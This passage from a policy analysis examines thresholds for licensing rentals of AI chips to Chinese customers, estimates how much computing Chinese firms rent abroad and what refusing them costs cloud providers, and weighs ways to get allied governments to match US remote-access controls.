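TPP is a poor measure of how fast a chip runs AI models, because a chip generating text often spends more time reading the model from memory than calculating. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of only about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's. Yet IFP found it 20% faster than the H100 at running models, roughly in line with its faster memory (4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350). The advantage shrinks when the chip processes long documents, which takes more calculation. The H20's TPP and density also fall below the lowest level in entry 3A090, so it does not seem to count towards the 12 million.

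BIS dealt with this for single chips in January 2026 by adding a limit on memory bandwidth to the one on TPP. Allied governments could set a similar limit for rentals, based on the total memory bandwidth of the chips a customer rents. This would help only if they counted chips like the H20, even where their export control lists do not cover them.

### The cost of a wrong number

If the threshold is too low, regulators spend their time on customers who pose little risk. The AI Diffusion Rule required exporters to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP made under its small-order exemption. If the allies adopted that figure as their threshold, a customer would reach it with 203 H100s or 23 Rubin chips. A Chinese carmaker that runs a voice assistant for its European drivers might need a licence, and officials would have to read its application alongside those of companies training large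 models. Some customers would move to providers outside the allied group or to Chinese chips, and the allies would lose the revenue and records from those customers.

If the threshold is too high, covered companies can train strong models without seeking permission. Assuming 40% utilisation, a customer with 50 million TPP could reach 10²⁵ operations in 93 days at 16-bit precision and in about 46 days at 8-bit. At the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, the customer would need three days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 29 days to reach 10²⁶. A very high threshold made sense in that order because it only required companies to report such clusters.

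A high chip-level threshold can have the same effect through sales. IFP (2026) estimated that the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. That would give Chinese AI laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in the year. One million H200s total 15.8 billion TPP, about 1,300 times the limit on rentals. BIS may approve far fewer, but a partner government could fairly ask why its providers should refuse to rent 800 chips to a Chinese customer while Washington considers allowing sales of hundreds of thousands to China.

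Setting the threshold too high does damage that is harder to undo than setting it too low, because customers keep any models they have trained. This is a reason to start low and raise the threshold if it catches too many harmless customers. But a low threshold first hurts providers in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments may then refuse to adopt it. A threshold of 25 million TPP that ten countries apply could restrict more computing than one of 12 million that only the United States applies.

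### How a fixed figure ages

Over time, a fixed threshold becomes too strict for ordinary customers and too lenient for AI developers. Chips get faster and cheaper, so customers need fewer of them to reach it. The limit that took 2,404 A100s takes only 86 Rubin chips, and a medium-sized company may soon reach it with an ordinary order. Meanwhile, developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If they halved the computation needed every year, after three years 12 million TPP would be as useful to them as 96 million is today, and a model that now takes 386 days to train would take 48.

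Whether governments should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to keep Chinese developers a fixed distance behind the leaders, it should rise as the leaders' clusters grow. The company limits in the AI Diffusion Rule did this, increasing eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. At that rate, a threshold of 12 million TPP would reach 96 million by late 2028. But if governments want to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that helps design biological weapons, the threshold should fall, because producing such a model takes less computation over time. BIS justifies its controls on both grounds. Its partners may care more about one than the other, and they would then disagree about every revision even if they had agreed on the first threshold.

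The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried several ways to keep its figures current in the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the company limits through 2027 in advance and planned to review later ones every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments. A published schedule lets companies plan, but it depends on a forecast that may be wrong. BIS also set some limits as percentages, such as allowing certain approved companies to place no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside the favoured group. A percentage limit rises automatically as chips get faster, but 7% of a large company's computing can be an enormous amount.

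BIS used a floor that moved with the technology for its control on model weights. The control exempted any model that took less computation to train than developers would need to match the best openly published model, because anyone could already download something as good. A rental threshold could follow the same principle, but a covered company could then raise its own limit by publishing the best open model.

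### Four ways to harmonise

The simplest agreement is for every government to write the same figure into its law, which providers can understand and negotiators can announce. This works only if the governments also agree on the list of chips, the treatment of different precisions and the area over which they add up use. Governments can make mistakes even when copying simple numbers, as the EU did in the 16-bit example in its chip list. A fixed figure would also start to become outdated immediately, and changing it might take an act of parliament in one country and a ministerial order in another.

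A shared formula would make the assumptions visible. Governments could choose the training run they want to delay and the time they want it to take, then calculate the threshold:

Threshold in TPP = (operations × bit length) ÷ (10¹² × utilisation × seconds)

For 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 51 million TPP at 16 bits, 26 million at 8 bits and 13 million at 4 bits, the last of which is close to the American limit. A government that wanted a higher threshold would have to say which assumption it disputed. Officials could update the precision or the number of operations in a yearly review without reopening the whole agreement. The formula covers only training, so limits on running models would need a separate calculation based on memory bandwidth or the number of users a service could reach.

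Neither method stops a customer from renting below the limit in several places. To prevent this, governments would have to add together everything a customer's corporate group rents from all providers in the participating countries. With a shared limit of 12 million TPP, the Beijing company's first contract for 700 H100s would be allowed, and its second would bring the total to 22 million and require a licence. But the second provider may not know about the first contract.

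The AI Diffusion Rule offers a partial precedent. Before using the exemption for small orders, an exporter had to have the buyer certify that its purchases from all exporters that year were within the limit. A cloud customer could sign a similar declaration covering its whole group, though governments would need independent records to catch false declarations. Adding up use across providers would also justify a higher threshold than 12 million, since each customer would have only one allowance instead of a new one at every data centre.

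Governments could instead agree on a list of named customers and require a licence for any rental to them. A list requires no calculation and applies equally to training and running models. But it would cover a rental of one server as well as one of 10,000 unless it set a minimum rental size. It would also miss new companies. A list drawn up in 2023 would probably have left out DeepSeek, which was founded that year. Some partners would also object because they don't recognise other countries' lists.

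Of these methods, counting by customer does the most to close the gap between countries, and would be worth adopting even if the governments could not agree on a single limit. Suppose Japan set its limit at 12 million TPP and Germany at 20 million, but both counted everything a customer rented in either country. A customer with 15 million TPP in Germany would need a Japanese licence for its first server in Tokyo. If each country counted separately, the customer would get a fresh allowance in Japan even if the two limits were identical. Once they count by customer, the governments could use a shared formula and an annual review to bring their limits closer together, and keep a short list of companies that officials already know to be a risk.

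The United States could make a common threshold easier to set by changing its own rule first, while the comment period is still open. If BIS keeps counting each data centre separately, partners that copy the rule will also copy its gap.

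## Estimating the cost to domestic cloud providers

Suppose Japan adds up everything a customer rents in the country, while Germany keeps counting each data centre separately. The Beijing internet company rents 700 H200 chips from one Tokyo provider and asks a second for another 700. The second rental would need a Japanese licence, so the company rents those chips in Frankfurt instead, and the second provider loses the contract.

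Providers use cases like this to argue against moving ahead of the allies. The full argument has four premises:

1. A stricter rule at home drives customers away from domestic providers or raises the providers' costs.
2. The customers can rent the same computing in an allied country.
3. The domestic providers cannot replace the lost income by renting the chips to someone else.
4. The loss weakens the home industry and so undermines the policy's own aim, which is to stay ahead in AI.

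The argument is weak if a government only copies the American rule, which already applies to providers in both Japan and Germany. A Japanese law with the same limit would add paperwork, but customers would gain nothing by moving to Germany. Japanese providers would lose business to allied countries only if Japan's law went further than the American one, for example by counting a customer's rentals from different providers toward a single limit.

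### How much computing Chinese companies rent

BIS did not say how much computing was at issue when it announced the remote access rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. The most detailed outside estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision with that of Nvidia's H100.

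ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. By its count, remote access is their largest source of computing power, ahead of Chinese chipmakers (about 904,000), legal purchases from foreign companies (about 460,000) and smuggling (about 452,000).

ChinaTalk estimated the remote figure with a simulation that gave each known cluster a plausible range of sizes, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and Oracle was the largest uncertainty among the known projects. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

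The second part of the analysis estimates how much computing China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and training runs need. Its total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is almost the same as the total from counting chips, but the match depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The workloads account for only 558,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million by assuming that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

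King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. The upper bound is roughly everything available for commercial rent worldwide after American AI laboratories have taken their share. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

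South-east Asia accounts for the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the New York Times examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes 30% of the demand from very large cloud companies in East and South-east Asia, excluding mainland China, to Chinese firms. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that losing Chinese customers would hurt South-east Asia badly.

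In Malaysia the share may be higher. The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) quoted Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm specialising in Chinese AI businesses, as calling Chinese companies the "primary clients" of the country's data centres. Gao's firm has an interest in promoting that view, but analysts quoted in the article gave plausible reasons for the demand, including cheap electricity, stable relations with China and access to chips that Chinese companies cannot buy at home.

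The size of a data centre is weak evidence of who uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one site in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all remote access. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Chinese companies might be renting most of that site or none of it.

### Reported contracts

The customer and chip count are publicly known for only a few large rentals. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. A month later Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. Both cases appear in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation.

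The largest reported project is ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia for about 500 systems with some 36,000 B200s, worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said in March 2026 that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, as w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported. That is about 4% of the planned value, so most of the project was not yet running.

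The table adds ByteDance's contract with the British provider Nscale in Norway. Its last column treats every chip as a B200.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Reported value | What the reports establish | Multiple of the 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | None given | Chips in use | 7 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | $1.2 billion | Contract | 45 |
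| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 | Over $2.5 billion | Plan, partly installed at most | 108 |
| ByteDance | Norway | Over 2,000 | None given | Access through a subsidiary | 6 |

These total about 55,300 chips, or 126,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of ChinaTalk's median and less than a fifth of King's lower bound, even counting ByteDance's Malaysian plan in full. The rest of each estimate depends on less detailed reports, tender documents and assumptions.

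Tan uses INF Tech to illustrate the argument that individual rentals are too small to worry about, since 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train one. That many chips may be far too few to train the largest American models, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H800.

### What a refused contract costs

The income a provider loses depends on the price of the chips, how long they stand idle and how much less the next customer pays:

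Lost income = chips × hourly price × (idle hours + discount × hours rented to the new customer)

Rental prices depend on how they are measured. H100s cost $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap is wider for newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of only $5.45 for the newest group of chips, but that group includes cheaper models.

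Suppose a provider turns down a one-year contract for 1,000 H100s. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the contract would have earned about $24 million (1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.74). Where a discount applies, the table assumes it is 20%.

| What happens to the chips | Income lost on 1,000 H100s at $2.74 | Income lost on 1,000 B200s at $9.52 |
|---|---|---|
| New customer at once, same price | $0 | $0 |
| New customer at once, 20% discount | $4.8 million | $16.7 million |
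| Idle for six months, then same price | $12.0 million | $41.7 million |
| Idle for six months, then 20% discount | $14.4 million | $50.0 million |

Leaving chips idle saves some electricity, but not enough to change the cost estimate much. If each H100 uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, six months of idleness saves about $0.7 million.

The top two rows look more realistic than the bottom two at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for a cluster to rent with trying to buy drugs. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the shortage, but prices also point to a shortage. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that spot rents for B200s rose 28% between May and November 2026, and rents on 12-month contracts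 rose 22%.

A provider could gain from losing a customer in such a market. If it had rented out B200s in May for a year and the customer left in November, it could sign a new 12-month contract at a price 22% higher. Even if the chips first stood idle for about two months, they would earn as much in the 12 months after the customer left as they would have at the old price.

Long contracts change this calculation because they protect providers from falling rents as their chips age. In Sarı's index, the median price for the oldest group of chips fell by 40% between October 2024 and November 2026. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of South-east Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years.

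Suppose a customer leaves after the first year of a five-year contract for 1,000 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour. The provider immediately finds a replacement at the same price and keeps every chip rented, but rents fall by 15% a year after the second year. Over the last four years of the original term, the provider would earn about $19.5 million less than the contract guaranteed.

Banks care about that guarantee too. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese customers recently asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed, citing due diligence. A small provider could run out of money during such a delay, even if plenty of other customers want its chips.

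One provider can also find a new customer more easily than a whole region can at once. South-east Asia's data centres can serve customers elsewhere, so an industry insider overstated the problem in telling Yicai Global that the region could not absorb their output without Chinese demand. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* describes one such customer, OpenAI. But its expansion involves new data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it does not directly help a provider whose H100s Alibaba has just stopped using.

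Multiplying ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100-equivalents by $2.74 an hour gives a rough ceiling for the whole market of about $24.6 billion a year. If providers found new customers for all of this capacity at a 20% discount, they would lose about $4.9 billion a year. The ceiling is probably much too high. Yicai Global cites a forecast from a Chinese state research institute that computing services across South-east Asia would earn a little over $10 billion in 2026, from customers of every nationality. Chinese companies also rent in Japan, Europe and the United States, but that explains little of the difference. Either they rent less than ChinaTalk estimates or, more likely, they pay much less than $2.74 an hour on long contracts.

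### Where the refused customers go

The provider loses the same amount whatever the refused customer does next, but the policy achieves less if the customer finds chips elsewhere. If a customer refused 1,000 chips in Tokyo finds 500 in Frankfurt, the rule has denied it only 500. The table below uses the $4.8 million loss from the 20% discount. The last column applies the same shares to ChinaTalk's median, assuming that every provider in one group of countries refuses its Chinese customers and that some of those customers move to providers in another group.

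| Share of refused demand that moves | Chips denied out of 1,000 | Provider's lost income per chip denied | H100-equivalents denied out of 1.03 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | $4,800 | 1,030,000 |
| 25% | 750 | $6,400 | 770,000 |
| 50% | 500 | $9,600 | 510,000 |
| 75% | 250 | $19,200 | 260,000 |
| 90% | 100 | $48,000 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No chips denied | 0 |

The share of demand that moves elsewhere matters as much as the size of the market. The rule denies Chinese companies 450,000 H100-equivalents whether they rent 600,000 and move a quarter of them elsewhere or rent 1.8 million and move three-quarters. Governments therefore gain as much from learning where refused customers go as from better estimating how much they rent.

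It is hard to assume both that customers can easily switch providers and that providers cannot replace them. In a shortage, the Tokyo provider finds a new customer within days, but the Beijing company struggles to find 700 chips in Frankfurt. In a glut, the company moves easily and the Tokyo chips stand idle. A strict national rule therefore costs providers the most, and achieves the least, when computing is plentiful. Because computing is scarce in late 2026, tightening the rules now would cost them fairly little.

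A shortage does not guarantee that the policy works, though. A rich Beijing company can outbid another customer in Frankfurt, and that customer may then rent the available chips in Tokyo. The Tokyo provider loses almost nothing, but the Beijing company still gets its computing.

Customers also face practical limits on moving. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists scarce allocations, queues, delays in sending data across borders and less freedom to customise the machines. Supply outside the United States is also limited. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves less than 30% for all other owners, including those in China. If the American companies refuse a customer, providers based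 in allied countries can replace only part of the lost computing.

Early reports suggest that much of the demand refused under the American rule will not go to allied countries. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting part of theirs, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027.

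Spending shifted to Chinese suppliers buys less computing. AsiaOne's sources said domestic factories cannot keep up with demand, and three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing access to foreign computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope to get the rule softened. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also had a reason to reassure investors, and he still said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

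These plans may change, because the companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much to move. The result applies more to the American rule than to a national law in Japan or Germany, because the American rule covers large rentals in all allied countries at once. A customer that faces a stricter law only in Japan has much less reason to turn to Huawei.

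The United States is the one place where Chinese companies can still rent American chips in large numbers, because the November rule does not appear to cover data centres there. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. If that happens, the rule will move business from Malaysia to Virginia without denying Chinese companies much computing. Tan thinks they have so far preferred other countries because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home. Some may accept that risk if they have no other way to get B200s. The Remote Access Security Act could block these rentals if it became law.

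### Does the home industry suffer?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made the strongest industry statement of the competitiveness argument when it told BIS that the AI Diffusion Rule risked giving up important markets and would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. It said limits on each country's computing would push foreign customers towards other technology, even if it was "less advanced and secure". The association represents companies with more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, so its members would have lost the sales.

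Some of its objections concern the rule's design more than its strictness. The rule gave India and Luxembourg the same computing limit. It also gave companies an incentive to apply early for more chips than they needed, partly to keep competitors out, and a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. A government could avoid all these problems and still have a strict rule, for instance by setting no limit per country and controlling only large rentals to covered customers.

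The association's argument about foreign alternatives is more relevant to cloud rentals. It cited Alibaba Cloud's new AI tools for customers abroad and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. These examples show that Chinese providers were expanding, but not that American rules had driven customers to them.

The association also asked that controls reflect whether foreign products of similar quality are available in sufficient quantity. By that test, the controls on AI chips look effective for now. Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export, and AsiaOne's sources do not expect Chinese supply to meet even domestic demand. The controls could look less effective in five years, particularly if Tencent's money helps Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs, improve their products.

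That possibility is the best reason to accept the premise about the policy's aim. Money that Tencent would have spent on American chips, directly or through a Malaysian provider, will pay for Chinese research instead. But Beijing was already pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips before November 2026, so the rule did not start this shift, though it probably sped it up.

Two American cloud companies also campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued in January 2025 that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. A month later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to loosen the limits on countries outside the favoured group. Both companies wanted to build data centres in those countries. Oracle's connection with the ByteDance cluster in Johor also gave it a more specific interest.

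The competitiveness argument applies better to the 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers than to the AI Diffusion Rule. The proposal would have applied to American providers but not to German or Singaporean ones, so a customer that disliked showing identity documents could have switched to a foreign provider, even if it had no connection to China. The trade association CTA complained that the scheme was too broad, an objection that is strongest for small accounts, where a check may cost more than the account earns in profit. A careful ownership check that costs $100,000 adds less than half a per cent to a contract worth $24 million a year.

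American companies have different interests in these rules. Chipmakers want more customers and cloud providers want their machines rented, but American AI developers may gain if their Chinese competitors have less computing power. According to Tan's summary, supporters of cloud controls argue that rentals help Chinese developers catch up and could let them take market share from the American companies that paid for the original research. Nvidia replies that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both effects are plausible. An estimate that counts only lost rent or chip sales leaves out the possible gain to American AI developers, which could be larger than those losses.

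Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that the Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing scheme for AI chips in March 2026 and withdrew it a little over a week later, after American AI companies objected. If an allied government matches a strict American rule, Washington could drop the rule under similar pressure and leave the ally's providers as the only ones still turning customers away.

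### When local providers are the ones at a disadvantage

In Singapore and Malaysia, the November rule requires local cloud providers to get a licence for new AI chips but exempts providers with American parent companies. Garekar described the result as a two-tier market that favours Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google.

Licensing delays alone can be expensive. Suppose a Singaporean provider in Johor orders 1,000 H100s and waits three months for a licence, while an American competitor there installs the same chips immediately. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the Singaporean company loses about $6 million in rental revenue. For 1,000 B200s at $9.52, it loses nearly $21 million. It may lose even more afterwards, because a customer that needs computing power this month will sign with the American company and may stay for years.

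The first effects included a reported pause in server shipments as well as paperwork. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners that it would temporarily suspend shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a single unnamed industry insider quoted by Yicai Global. The pause may be short, but a provider that has borrowed money for a new building still pays interest while it waits for servers.

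Data centre and cloud projects made up RM95.8 billion, or close to 44%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, according to eWeek. Some approved projects never go ahead, but few governments would ignore a foreign rule that affects such a large share of investment. Indonesia has asked its industry how the rule might affect operations and investment (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

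The AI Diffusion Rule favoured American providers in a similar way. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explained that a country outside the favoured group could get round its computing limit by working with cloud companies that Washington had vetted. This would mainly have benefited the large American providers. The complaint comes from American industry as well as South-east Asia. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of a "global oligopoly" that would hurt both smaller American cloud companies and foreign ones.

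One reasonable argument for treating American companies differently is that US authorities can demand records from an American parent and prosecute its managers, which they cannot easily do with a private company in Johor. But the test is where the parent has its headquarters, which is a poor guide to how well a provider checks its customers. A careless American provider can get chips without the licence that a Singaporean provider needs even if it investigates who owns each customer.

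The preference may also weaken cooperation. American officials want local providers to check who owns their customers and turn some of them away. If those providers do this and still wait longer for chips than their American competitors, they have little commercial reason to support a matching law at home. Malaysia could lose its Chinese customers because of one part of the rule and its other customers to American providers because of another.

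### Do customers leave to avoid American law?

A company might choose a European or Asian provider, even if no rule stops it from using an American one, because it fears that US authorities will read its data or that a new rule will cut off its account in the middle of a project. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies outside the favoured group some reason to fear being cut off, although BIS never enforced it.

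The evidence that AI customers have moved for this reason is weak. Tencent rented in Japan and ByteDance in Malaysia and Norway, which fits Tan's view that Chinese companies avoid data centres on American soil. But they had other reasons to go abroad. TechSpot relayed a Singapore-based data centre executive's remark that renting in the region was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a legal way to use it. Both were available in the United States too, so cost, available space and privacy may all have played a part. The ByteDance cluster linked to Oracle also suggests that some Chinese customers accept an American company's involvement.

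Customers from other countries provide a better test, since they have less to fear from the controls on China. So far, they have not obviously abandoned American clouds. McKinsey attributes 70% of demand from very large cloud companies in East and South-east Asia to Western providers, and Tan puts planned American investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. These figures mostly predate the November rule and cannot show how many customers would have chosen American providers under different laws. A better measure would be non-American providers' share of new contracts over the next year with customers that have no Chinese owner.

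Changing provider could also leave such customers exposed to US export controls. A German company that moves from Microsoft to a German cloud may make its data harder for American authorities to obtain. But if the German cloud runs on Nvidia chips, US export rules still apply to those chips, and BIS can still restrict the provider's next order. To escape that risk, the company would need a provider whose chips are outside American control. Most of those chips come from China, where manufacturers cannot meet domestic demand.

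## Getting other governments to adopt matching rules

A German or Malaysian law that copied the American remote access rule would cost local providers little, because they already have to follow the American one. The benefit to Washington would be much larger, because German or Malaysian officers could search a data centre and fine its owner, and the law could cover Chinese-made chips that may fall outside US jurisdiction. But the partner government would risk a dispute with Beijing, so it needs a reason to act. The six routes below differ mainly in what that reason is.

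| Route | How it works | Time to take effect | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | US law follows the chip abroad | Days | Foreign providers and their suppliers | Local officials have nothing to enforce; buyers look for other chips |
| Country tiers | Access to chips depends on a country's rank | Months | Countries below the top tier | Low-ranked partners object, and so do American sellers |
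| Licence conditions on one data centre | The owner accepts security and customer rules in return for chips | Months for each site | The data centre's owner | No local law results, and there are too many sites |
| Bilateral agreement | Each government changes its own law | About a year | The partner's companies | The match is partial and dates slip |
| Small group | Like-minded governments agree on common rules | A year or more | Members' companies, unevenly | Members sign statements in place of duties |
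| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states agree on a common list | Years | All members' exporters | One member blocks, and key host countries do not belong |

The United States is using the first three at once. Its November 2026 rule applies to chips abroad, requires extra licences for five countries, and lets BIS set terms for each applicant.

### Acting alone

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply its chip controls abroad without a vote by any foreign parliament. A cloud provider in Frankfurt has obligations to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as soon as it installs an Nvidia chip. It complies mostly because it wants to be able to buy more chips. This gives the United States strong leverage while American chips are scarce and better than the alternatives, and less if either changes.

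Other countries can copy the American practice of regulating goods abroad. In October 2025 China announced a licence requirement for certain foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths account for as little as 0.1% of the value, then suspended it the following month during a trade truce. A government that accepts American authority over a server in Johor will find it harder to reject Chinese authority over a motor assembled there.

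### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the fullest attempt to use access to chips as a reward. It required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement depending on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were based.

| Group | Members | How a local company could get AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members | Without an individual licence, if its ultimate parent was also in the group |
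| Middle | Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Under a licence that counted against a national limit, a data-centre authorisation or the small-order exemption |
| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau | By applying for a licence that BIS presumed it would deny |

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It therefore required licences worldwide, with exceptions for low-risk trade. The exception for the top group of countries covered only companies both located and headquartered in those countries, so a Singaporean provider's data centre in Tokyo did not qualify. Another exception covered chips that manufacturers needed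 to design, make or store products, which kept factories in countries such as Malaysia supplied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains the two authorisations, either of which a company could apply for if it wanted to build large data centres in the middle group. The universal authorisation was for companies headquartered in the top group, which could then build in many countries with one approval. The national authorisation was open, with some limitations, to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau, and gave the holder a separate allowance for each country.

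These authorisations mattered because companies otherwise shared a national limit. If a Singaporean provider in Malaysia had applied for an ordinary licence, its chips would have counted against Malaysia's total, and another company might already have used most of it. A national authorisation would have given the provider its own allowance. Chips for a holder of the universal authorisation did not count against Malaysia's total either, so a large American provider could have kept building after the total ran out.

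In return, BIS wanted control over how the data centre operated. Its requirements covered ownership, cybersecurity, the supply chain and staff, and included FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government sets for its own cloud services. The owner of the chips had to apply. Because other companies might own or guard the building, BIS could ask each company for written assurances. This is more careful than the November 2026 rule, which leaves companies to work out among themselves who needs the licence.

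The Biden White House also offered to double the national limit of any middle-group country whose government signed an arrangement aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with the United States. No country is known to have signed one in the four months before BIS abandoned the rule.

The ranking of countries caused much of the trouble. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that it restricted some EU members and their companies, and described EU purchases of American chips as an economic opportunity for the United States. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the top group. EU law lets most dual-use goods move freely between member states, so a company could have driven a server from Berlin to Warsaw without an EU licence but would still have needed an American one. Poland, a NATO member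 that hosts American troops, also objected, as did Switzerland.

BIS said it was dropping the rule in May 2025 mainly because the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The timing suggests another reason. President Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce large data-centre projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-group countries, and the rule's national limits would have hindered those projects.

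The European objections show that a ranking needs reasons a government can read and act on. They do not rule out ranking countries altogether, since BIS could have promoted Poland or dropped the national limits while keeping the tiers. The November rule brought back a smaller ranking, a list of five high-risk countries. It sets out how the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, but a partner considering changing its law will want an equally clear process for getting off it.

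### One data centre at a time

For the Gulf projects, the United States negotiated individual deals instead of sorting countries into tiers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protecting American technology from diversion. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

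Under such a deal, a company that breaks its licence conditions violates US export law and can lose its supply of chips, but the Emirati government's promise to align its regulations is a political commitment that no court would enforce.

This method appeals to Washington because it lets the US require a named operator to refuse covered customers in a particular building without waiting for a law that applies to every operator in the country. But it doesn't scale well. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reported that Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. Not all will use AI chips, but BIS could not negotiate and supervise a Gulf-style bargain with each one that does.

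### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee whose members could veto one another's sensitive sales to communist countries. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with a broader membership and weaker powers. Its 42 member states agree on lists of arms and dual-use items to control, but each decides for itself whether to approve an export.

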